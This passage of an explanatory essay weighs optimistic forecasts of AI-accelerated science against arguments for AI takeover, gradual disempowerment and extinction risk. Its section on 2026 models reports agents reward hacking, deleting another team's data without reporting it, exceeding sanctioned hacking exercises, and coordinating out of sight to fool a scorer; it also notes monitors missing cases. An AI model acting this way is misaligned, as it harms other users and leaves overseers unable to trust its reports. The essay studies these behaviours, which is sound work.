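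An optimist can reply that new knowledge sometimes makes an old problem easier to solve. People can catch malaria repeatedly and need treatment each time. As Amodei says, a vaccine that worked after one dose would put far less strain on a struggling health service.

### How much could more intelligence discover?

Amodei's forecast assumes what he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guesses that it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He rejects "the Singularity", by which he means a world transformed within seconds or days, but his own forecast would still count as accelerating change.

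Clark told the IMF audience that the world's ten million or so researchers might one day have a billion virtual colleagues, and that one human scientist could lead hundreds or thousands of them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

Extra researchers achieve little if something else is in short supply. Amodei compares this to an air force that hires more pilots after running out of planes. He lists five things that could limit what intelligence achieves:

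- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than measurements to test them
- complexity, because nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and governments
- the laws of physics

He expects intelligence to make many of these avoidable over time, for instance through new laboratory tests on cells that replace experiments on live animals.

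He expects a tenfold speed-up because, he argues, roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, usually by providing a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have been made sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

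CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks, because part of the delay came from missing data, one of the limits on Amodei's own list. The clue to what CRISPR did came only in 2005, when researchers found that the DNA between its repeated sequences matched the DNA of viruses. Finding that match required genome databases that barely existed in the 1980s.

Amodei's argument also doesn't fully support the tenfold figure. If major discoveries account for half of all progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half continues at its old pace, biology speeds up only 5.5 times. He thinks most other progress follows from the major discoveries, but much of it consists of routine experiments that take as long as before.

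His forecast for cancer has a similar gap. He says death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year, and that cuts of 95 per cent or more seem possible. At 2 per cent a year, death rates would fall by 64 per cent in fifty years and 87 per cent in a century. AI would therefore have to improve on the existing trend, not just compress it.

### What AI had added to science by late 2026

AI has begun to produce new knowledge in mathematics. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Clark reports that a system running an unreleased Anthropic model had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and a computer checked every step. Altman correctly predicted that 2026 would bring systems capable of novel insights.

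The evidence from theoretical physics is less clear. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 49 of 50 previously unpublished problems for less than $3 each. Experts changed several of their own answers after the models gave different ones. But solving a problem someone else has set is easier than finding one worth solving, and the researchers who ran the test cautioned that AI agents had not yet led any new advance in theoretical physics.

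AI is worse at explaining observations. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested how well AI agents could propose the mechanism behind a set of findings. The best agent, which ran an OpenAI model older than GPT-6, scored 22.7 points below a reference answer on easy tasks and 32.1 below on hard ones.

The newest models seem to be becoming more cautious in scientific work. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes a test in which agents had to measure a material's thermal properties using a simulator that sometimes left out real physics. At their default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reliably handled the missing physics.

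Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, give the broadest picture of AI use in ordinary research. They combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 American and British researchers. Nearly half of those surveyed used AI every day. On average, they reported saving almost seven hours a week and spending most of that time on more research.

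Saving seven hours in a 50-hour week makes room for about 16 per cent more work, far from a tenfold speed-up. The scientists also estimated the seven hours themselves, and most of the study's authors work for Google. But hours saved don't count discoveries that nobody would have made without AI, and respondents did report more insights from other fields.

Nearly half of the scientists in the same survey reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. They also spent substantial time checking AI output and drifted towards safer questions. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery is still held back by "the types of tasks that AI may not yet be very good at".

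Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar pattern among 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages. In a survey, 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. However, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that the 250 respondents were asked about an imaginary discovery ten years away. Their answers measure hope among people who had already chosen to use ChatGPT.

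### Trials, construction and politics

A backlog of ideas is useful only if someone can test them. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes the optimists' case that AI helps even where physical experiments limit the speed of research, because it can compare all the earlier results with the competing hypotheses and design a more informative next experiment.

Start-ups are also trying to speed up laboratory work. Clark describes Petrichor, which is building a biology laboratory where AI systems can submit a written experiment and receive the data without a person in between. The company promises results "as quickly as the biology allows". This would remove the wait for a technician but wouldn't shorten the time cells take to grow.

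Amodei's best reply is that many experiments can run at once. A hundred five-year projects started together still take five years, but they produce a hundred results. This helps most when discoveries don't depend on one another, and he believes most of the important ones don't. Running so many projects at once requires far more laboratories, equipment and patients, which software alone can't supply.

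He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The statistics support him, since by the usual standards a trial comparing two groups needs roughly 16/*d*<sup>2</sup> patients in each, where *d* is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with a *d* of 0.8 needs 25.

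A more effective drug doesn't make rare side effects easier to find. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, researchers must treat about 3,000 people. Greater effectiveness doesn't always shorten trials, either. Amodei points to the Covid vaccines, which he says regulators approved in nine months, but those trials ended quickly partly because so many volunteers were catching the virus. Researchers testing a drug to prevent dementia would have to wait for participants to grow old.

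Longevity is the most extreme case. Kurzweil expects people who look after their health to reach "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, when medicine will add at least a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. By Amodei's figures, life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, or 0.35 years per year. Ten times that rate would be 3.5 years per year, well above the one year needed for escape velocity. Amodei thinks life expectancy could double to 150.

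But much of the earlier gain in life expectancy came from saving children, which can't be repeated for adults. Amodei concedes this and instead cites evidence from biology that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent and that some turtles live for 200 years. He also admits that researchers might double the human lifespan within ten years without knowing it. To know, they would need a measurement in the body that reliably predicts how long a person will live, and none has yet been shown to do so.

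Construction has its own delays. In his essay, Altman imagines people building the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. The robots then run mines, factories and lorries and build more robots. This could make labour less of a limit if the robots work well outside the laboratory, but it would not settle who gives permission for the mines.

More intelligence may not help at all in politics. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, since it can help both sides of a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He proposes that democracies gain a clear lead in AI and offer to share the benefits with countries that join them. His optimism about politics therefore depends on democracies gaining that lead, which they could fail to do.

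In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, the IMF's head, Georgieva (2026), takes delays in adoption seriously and arrives at a much smaller number. She thinks AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade, which would leave the world economy about 5 per cent larger than otherwise. That would be a large gain, but far short of a singularity. Her estimate doesn't refute Amodei's forecast for biology, because a medical revolution could improve lives far more than it raised output.

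### Who would own the gains?

Altman's goal is to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, but this leaves open what would make its owners sell it cheaply.

Amodei suggests that markets and voters could spread the benefits, at least within rich countries. Markets turned mobile phones from a luxury into something nearly everyone owns, and he expects voters to demand access to treatments that transform their lives. But phones became cheap because many firms competed to make them, while Georgieva describes the AI industry as highly concentrated. Its largest cloud companies invest in AI developers, which then buy computing capacity from those companies.

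Models that anyone can download provide some competition, but they lag behind. In a test Clark describes, AI agents received up to $200 per task to train models for 21 tasks. With the full $200 per task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a gain of 58.8 points, while the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, achieved 29.6.

Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach poor countries within 5 to 10 years. He also says a "dream scenario" of 20 per cent yearly growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's present output per person in the same period. Starting from $2,000 per person, growth at that rate gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is roughly $13,000, so catching up would take a little over ten years, and longer if the population grows.

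Clark was more practical when Bhatt asked him in *Bangkok* who would capture the gains. He said that if he were finance minister of a low-income country, he would not buy power plants or data centres. He would spend a little on work placements for graduates and on measuring AI's effect on jobs, and put the rest into companies in the AI, science and robotics supply chains. This is sensible advice for a country that has such companies, but a country without them would have to buy shares abroad with money it needs now for schools and clinics.

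Cheap access to AI's products would not guarantee anyone an income. Amodei expects people to stay employed for some time, because if AI does 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent becomes more valuable. Georgieva told the Bangkok panel that the net effect on jobs was positive, but that many of the new ones were low-paid service jobs.

Amodei thinks that in the long run AI will become so capable and cheap that human labour loses its economic value. He mentions a universal basic income, or an economy run by AI systems that hand out resources to people, but says nobody has yet envisioned a good answer. Apart from control, the lack of an answer is the largest gap in the optimists' case. Workers can now bargain because employers need them. If employers no longer did, people without capital would depend on the goodwill of its owners, or on governments that can tax those owners.

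### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil thinks people will merge with machines, so the two will not have to compete. He expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its blood vessels during the 2030s and connect the neocortex, the layer that handles abstract thought, to artificial neurons in the cloud. He compares this to the earlier expansion of the neocortex in human ancestors, which made language and art possible, except that the skull would no longer limit the growth. He thinks people will have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

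Kurzweil uses gradual replacement to argue that the result would still be the same person. If surgeons replaced a small part of someone's brain with a device that did the same job, that person would survive. They could then replace the rest part by part until no biological tissue remained. Many philosophers accept each step but doubt the conclusion, since small changes can add up to a large one. Kurzweil can fairly answer that the body already replaces most of its molecules over time, and people don't regard this as death.

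Control is a harder problem for Kurzweil. If the artificial part of a mind is a million times as powerful as the biological part, the person's aims survive only if the artificial part shares them, which is the alignment problem again, inside a single mind. His dates also put human-level AI before the brain connections, so for some years people would live beside machines at least as capable as themselves without having merged with them. Amodei doubts that even powerful AI would make mind uploading, a related technology that copies a brain into software, practical within ten years.

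### What would remain worth doing?

Amodei thinks people would still find meaning in a world where the machines obey, diseases have disappeared and everyone is rich. Most people, he argues, are not the best in the world at anything and don't mind. He enjoys swimming and video games and doesn't care that others are better at them. Altman says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would regard many modern jobs as fake, yet the people who do them find them important.

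Bostrom thinks the difficulty goes deeper. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs a job, from deep redundancy, in which much of what people do in their free time also loses its point. A drug could make people fit without going to the gym, and a device might put knowledge straight into their brains without study. A machine might even calm and teach a child better than the parents could. Amodei's swimmer is safe from shallow redundancy, but someone who swims for health would no longer need to if a drug had the same effect.

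Bostrom replies that several kinds of value would survive. People could still feel pleasure and have richer experiences of beauty and understanding than anyone has today. They could do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. A machine can't achieve that goal for them, because the goal includes doing it themselves.

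Other people can also give us purposes. If a friend wants a song that you wrote, a machine can't provide it, even if it writes better songs. Clark told Bhatt that he would send his children to a human school even if a robot school produced better results. That preference is probably common, though it would be harder to keep if the children from the robot school did much better.

People would lose the chance to be needed for something that matters independently of anyone's wishes. No doctor could save a child's life, for example, because no child would need saving. Bostrom treats this as a real loss, and for some people it would be a heavy one. But few parents would want their child to stay sick so that a doctor's work could keep its meaning.

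## The pessimistic reading

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy had met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998, and Kurzweil's forecasts made him uneasy. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves. A nuclear bomb explodes only once and takes rare materials and large factories to build, but a few people with the right knowledge might be able to make an engineered germ that could spread by itself. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous kinds of work, a policy he called relinquishment.

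Joy also reprinted a passage from one of Kurzweil's books. It describes people who rely on machines so heavily that they can no longer safely switch them off. Joy thought the passage had merit, then discovered that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. In one of the futures Kaczynski described, people hand over one decision after another, without any violence, because the machines decide better.

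Later writers separated the fears that Joy had combined. Machines might take control against people's will, people might gradually give up control, or people might live safely but have nothing important left to do. The arguments for these fears share few premises, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### A machine that takes control

The argument that a machine like Good's would not meet his condition of staying docile has four premises:

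1. People will build superintelligence, through an intelligence explosion or by some slower route.
2. They will not reliably succeed in giving it the goals they intend.
3. Most other goals would give it a reason to gain resources and to stop people from interfering.
4. It would win a conflict with people.

If all four premises hold, humanity loses control permanently and may well die out. Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion apply only to the first premise.

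Bostrom supplied much of the reasoning for the second and third in *Superintelligence*. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is right, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see for itself that it ought to be kind. But the thesis concerns only what is possible, and gives no reason to think that a bad goal is likely.

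His second claim is that whatever an AI's final goal is, the AI will usually do better if it survives, keeps that goal, becomes more capable and acquires more resources. In his best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth, including its people, into paperclips.

This applies more strongly the more an AI could gain by fighting. Suppose it can live peacefully with 0.1 per cent of the world's resources, or try to seize them all and lose everything if it fails. If it values every extra unit of resources equally, trying has the higher expected value whenever the chance of success is above 0.1 per cent. If value rises only with the square root of resources, the chance must be above 3.2 per cent. If the AI can use only 0.1 per cent, it has no reason to try unless it expects people to take that away. The third premise therefore assumes that most goals have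 no natural limit, which is true of making paperclips but not of proving a particular theorem.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the most uncompromising version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow modern AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people developed a taste for sugar and sex, and later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Similarly, an AI trained to please people might come to want something that only accompanied pleasing them during training, and later find a way to get it without them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that such machines would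 rearrange the world "for their own weird purposes, and we die as a side effect".

The comparison makes the second premise plausible, but it can't support the certainty in the book's title. Developers test a model, find faults and train it again, whereas evolution had no process for checking what creatures wanted and correcting it along the way. People disagree about whether that correction is good enough.

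The mathematician Timothy Gowers discussed these questions with Yudkowsky in January 2025. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls arguing mainly that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now says he was offering little more than the objections that occur to people first, which have standard answers. The usual answer to this one is that a chess program can take your queen without feeling anything about winning.

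The psychologist Steven Pinker made a better reply in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thinks that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans have both because they evolved through competition, but engineers have no need to build an urge for power into a machine. He also finds it absurd that an AI could be clever enough to conquer the world yet fail to realise that nobody wanted the planet turned into paperclips. Finally, he argues that engineers improve their products step by step and test them before relying on them.

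Bostrom could accept what Pinker says about dominance. His machine seeks resources as a means, much as someone saving for a house wants money without loving it. Pinker's point about stupidity fails because an AI could understand what people wanted and still not be trying to provide it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in hacking exercises and then carried them out anyway. Pinker's appeal to testing is much stronger, since engineers made aircraft safe by testing them. But they also learned from crashes, and nobody could learn from a mistake that ended human control.

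Dennett asked why people would build machines with goals of their own. He wanted intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues, and thought the real danger was that people would trust machines with decisions far beyond the machines' competence. A tool that only answers questions would have no reason to take control of a power station. Companies have since built agents because customers pay for AI that finishes a job by itself, so Dennett's reply is now more useful as a policy proposal than as reassurance.

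### How the models of 2026 behave

If testing is the best answer to the takeover argument, the results matter. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, behavior researchers call reward hacking. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the tracker tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

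| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The samples are small, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Claude Opus 5, which is evidence against the simple view that models behave worse as they become more capable. The wide gap between companies also suggests that developers can reduce cheating considerably if they try.

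A rate of 0.8 per cent is still one run in 125. An agent that met a hundred such temptations, each with that chance of cheating, would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once. Gray Swan chose scenarios that tempt agents, so the rate in everyday work is presumably lower. The company pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

Other tests are less reassuring about OpenAI's models. Before the release of an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulated security exercises. AISI switched off the filters that normally block attacks, to see what the model would attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the exercise, through software those targets relied on, more often than two older OpenAI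 models did. OpenAI may have corrected this by version 6.2, or the two tests may measure different things, but in either case one low score is a poor summary of how a model behaves.

The counts contain errors. In a separate study of cheating, AISI used another AI to read the models' reasoning and actions. This monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its results as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, likewise presents its cheating figures as what its tool detected rather than as facts about any model.

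Agents may also behave worse in groups than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 per cent cheated. When agents were told that a reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Cheating carried over to new problems and spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents. Something similar happened before the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the scorer.

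These results support the second premise of the takeover argument. Developers didn't intend their agents to cheat, yet every company in Gray Swan's table has at least one model that does. The results provide little evidence about the third and fourth premises. An agent that deletes a file to finish its task is taking a shortcut, which is very different from seeking power over people, and none of these agents could have won a conflict with humanity.

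Good scores are harder to interpret as evidence about superintelligence. A model might score well because it is trying to do the task properly, or because it recognises a test and behaves accordingly. A weak model will probably make mistakes if it tries to deceive its testers, so a good score is some evidence that it isn't doing so. A much stronger model might make no mistakes, and would then score well either way. According to Reed's summary of an interview with the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, Irving thinks that the companies' alignment plans could work, but that all the evidence for them comes from models that remain subhuman in important respects. AISI adds that harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models could find more damaging cheats that are harder to detect.

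### Control that slips away

Suppose developers solved alignment, and every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could still lose control, with no intelligence explosion and no hostile machine. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
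2. AI will replace that work and thought wherever it is better or cheaper.
3. As these systems need people less, people will have less influence over them.
4. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one makes the others harder to correct.

The economic argument starts from the fact that consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and that for over a century about 60 per cent of national income has gone to pay for work. Shops sell coffee because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their labour. If AI does the work, workers lose that income, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. Managers may also give up control, even if they would prefer to keep it, because a firm that insists on close human supervision will lose business to one that doesn't.

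If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of spending fell from nearly all of it to 5 per cent, people would be about five times as rich but have very little say over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and it need not look like a disaster. In their worst case, AI firms bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live. They also describe a scenario where wages rise for some years and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages now would not refute their argument.

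The argument about states is similar. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and people who obey the law without constant force, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need did much to bring about public schooling and the vote. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines would have little need for its citizens. In culture, ideologies that badly harmed their followers have tended to disappear along with the communities that held them. If AI systems can invent and spread ideas, a harmful ideology could survive after its human followers are gone.

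People would presumably notice all this and object. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion. This is the weakest step in their argument. Companies have always lobbied, and voters have still won factory laws and pensions that companies opposed.

Owners and voters in particular could resist. Somebody still owns the machines that replace workers, and if the owners are human, they will spend the profits on things humans want. The right to vote doesn't depend on having a job, and politicians eagerly court retired people, who do little paid work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in November 2026 that the American midterm elections had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, so voters can evidently respond before most of them have lost anything.

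Owners are less dependable than voters. Ownership could end up in very few hands, and an owner who cares about human control faces the same competition as everyone else. Voters can avoid that competition within their own country because a law binds every firm there, but it doesn't bind firms abroad. The example of pensioners is also weaker than it looks, because they live in states that still need their children.

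Oil states offer a rough test because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers. Many of them are autocracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it remained one and put much of the money into a public fund. That suggests citizens can keep control of a government that no longer needs their taxes if they have strong institutions before the oil revenue begins. But Norway has always needed human officials, police and soldiers, so it has never faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe.

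*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If voters can slow that progress, or tax it and share out the proceeds, people can act against gradual disempowerment for years before it becomes irreversible. In that respect it is less frightening than a takeover, but it is also easier to ignore because there may be no identifiable moment when control is lost.

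### People who no longer matter

The third pessimism grants that people survive, stay rich and keep their legal rights. Its premises are about value:

1. Part of what makes human life worthwhile is that people help to decide and discover things that matter.
2. Machines will do both better.
3. People will then stop making a difference to the results, and they will know it.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* asks what individuals would do with their days in such a world. The worry here is more that humanity as a whole would no longer shape its own history.

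Partly because of this worry, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced just after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026 that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers reports that Tsimerman feared extinction and felt that the kind of mathematics he enjoyed had little future. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls the American statesman Henry Kissinger's warning that democratic decision-making is in trouble if people rely on a system that is supposedly superior to them but can't explain its decisions. Citizens could still vote, but they would have no way to argue with the system's advice.

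The most encouraging reply comes from chess. A program on an ordinary phone can now beat the world champion, yet the game has flourished. The playing site Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, twenty-five years after Deep Blue defeated Kasparov. Professionals study with computers and still compete with one another in front of large audiences. Likewise, cars have been faster than sprinters for over a century, and crowds still watch the 100 metres.

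Not everyone adjusts. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even the best human player would face an opponent nobody could defeat. His reaction seems unusual, since most professionals kept playing.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that chess players, like Bostrom's golfers, play for the sake of the game, whereas a cancer researcher wants a cure. If a machine will find it first, the researcher can continue only as a hobby, and may even be in the way. Partnerships between people and machines may also be temporary, as they were in chess. For some years after 1997, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the human now adds little or nothing.

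Klainerman has a better defence of discovery, at least in mathematics. He argues that mathematicians seek understanding and use proof only to check it. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Soon afterwards Évariste Galois explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's theory changed algebra. If a machine supplied proofs without explanations, mathematicians would still have the work they value most, which is understanding why the results are true.

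But Tsimerman expects AI to produce good definitions and conjectures too, and if he is right, people would be learning mathematics instead of creating it. This would change nothing for most people, who have always learned what others discovered, but it would be a real loss for researchers.

Decisions are different because everyone has a share in them and people can choose to keep making them. A town may prefer to run its own affairs even if an outsider would run them better. That choice is easy to keep when the stakes are low. It becomes much harder if people die every year because humans still run a hospital or a power grid, and voters may then willingly give up control, one service at a time.

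### How likely is the worst?

Such fears reached a very large audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly agreed with him. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, quotes Hubinger's estimate and his admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low.

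Others have given their own estimates. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports his later remark. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist at AISI, puts the chance at about 50%, the highest figure of the four.

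| Who and when | What would happen | Within | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, July 2025 | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | Human extinction | No period given | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No period given | About 50% |

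The figures describe different events over different periods. Hinton's 2025 figure of 20 per cent over twenty years is twice Hubinger's minimum of 10 per cent over ten years, but if the risk is spread evenly over each period, both come to about 1 per cent a year. Hinton's figure is also for an event that need not kill everyone. Irving's figure has no deadline, so it cannot be converted to a yearly risk.

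All of these estimates are judgements. No known civilisation has built superintelligence, so forecasters have no past cases to count, as insurers do for house fires. They have to estimate how likely each step of an argument is and combine the results, and small disagreements multiply. Giving each of the four premises of the takeover argument a 90 per cent chance, given the ones before it, produces an overall probability of 66 per cent, while giving each a 50 per cent chance produces 6 per cent. Irving writes that he is "not claiming precision" and that his number reflects how many basic questions about AI remain open.

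Expert opinion is a less reliable guide than usual here, because leading experts disagree. Yann LeCun, whose standing in the field is comparable to Hinton's, is much less worried than Hinton. People who fear AI are also more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so a safety researcher's alarm is weaker evidence than the alarm of an expert picked at random. Alarm is stronger evidence when it comes from someone revising a view held for years. Paul Christiano, long known for thinking that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, said publicly in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

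Events will also do little to show who was right. If one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent, they give survival a probability of 99 and 90 per cent respectively. Humanity's survival would therefore favour the first forecast by only 1.1 to 1.

Gowers doesn't put a number on the risk, and he agreed to join the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new safety institute because he doesn't know how worried to be. He endorses Tsimerman's reasoning that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is right for a population of over eight billion, but nobody has measured how much mathematicians can lower the risk.

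## How much risk the promised benefits would justify

Two people may agree that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and will otherwise make humanity rich and healthy, yet disagree about whether to go ahead. Better forecasts would not settle this, because the two disagree about how much the outcomes matter. Someone who already lives comfortably may care little about becoming fifty times as rich, while someone with a fatal illness can't wait twenty years for a cure. People may also disagree about whether extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths because it also prevents all later lives.

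### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. In his simpler model, AI makes consumption per person grow by *g* = 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it brings a small chance *δ* of extinction. People choose how long to run the AI, after which consumption stays at the level it has reached.

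Their best choice depends on *v*, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

*δv* < *g*

As people get richer, *v* rises, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. If *δ* is 1 per cent, they should stop when *v* reaches 10.

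How much people benefit from getting richer depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number *γ*. When *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich the person already is. When *γ* is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

With logarithmic utility, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a cumulative extinction risk of 33 per cent. With *γ* = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have accepted a 4 per cent risk. If *δ* is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start, even with logarithmic utility, because 2 per cent times 6 is more than 10 per cent. Jones calls his two values of *δ* "completely made up", so the useful result is how much the answer changes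 between them.

His fuller model doesn't need a value for *δ*. It treats AI as a single gamble and calculates the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. AI might raise growth to 10 per cent or make consumption immediately infinite, and might also halve the death rate.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
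|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones finds the logarithmic results unappealing. With *γ* at 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Much of the economic literature uses values above 1. At those values, even a literal economic singularity would justify only a small risk unless it also made people live longer.

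### A one-step illustration

A simplified example, separate from Jones's own calculations, shows why the ceiling matters so much. Let life at present consumption be worth 6 units of utility and death 0. AI will multiply consumption by 50, but with probability *p* it kills everyone first. The gamble is worth taking if

*p* < 1 − 6/*u*(50)

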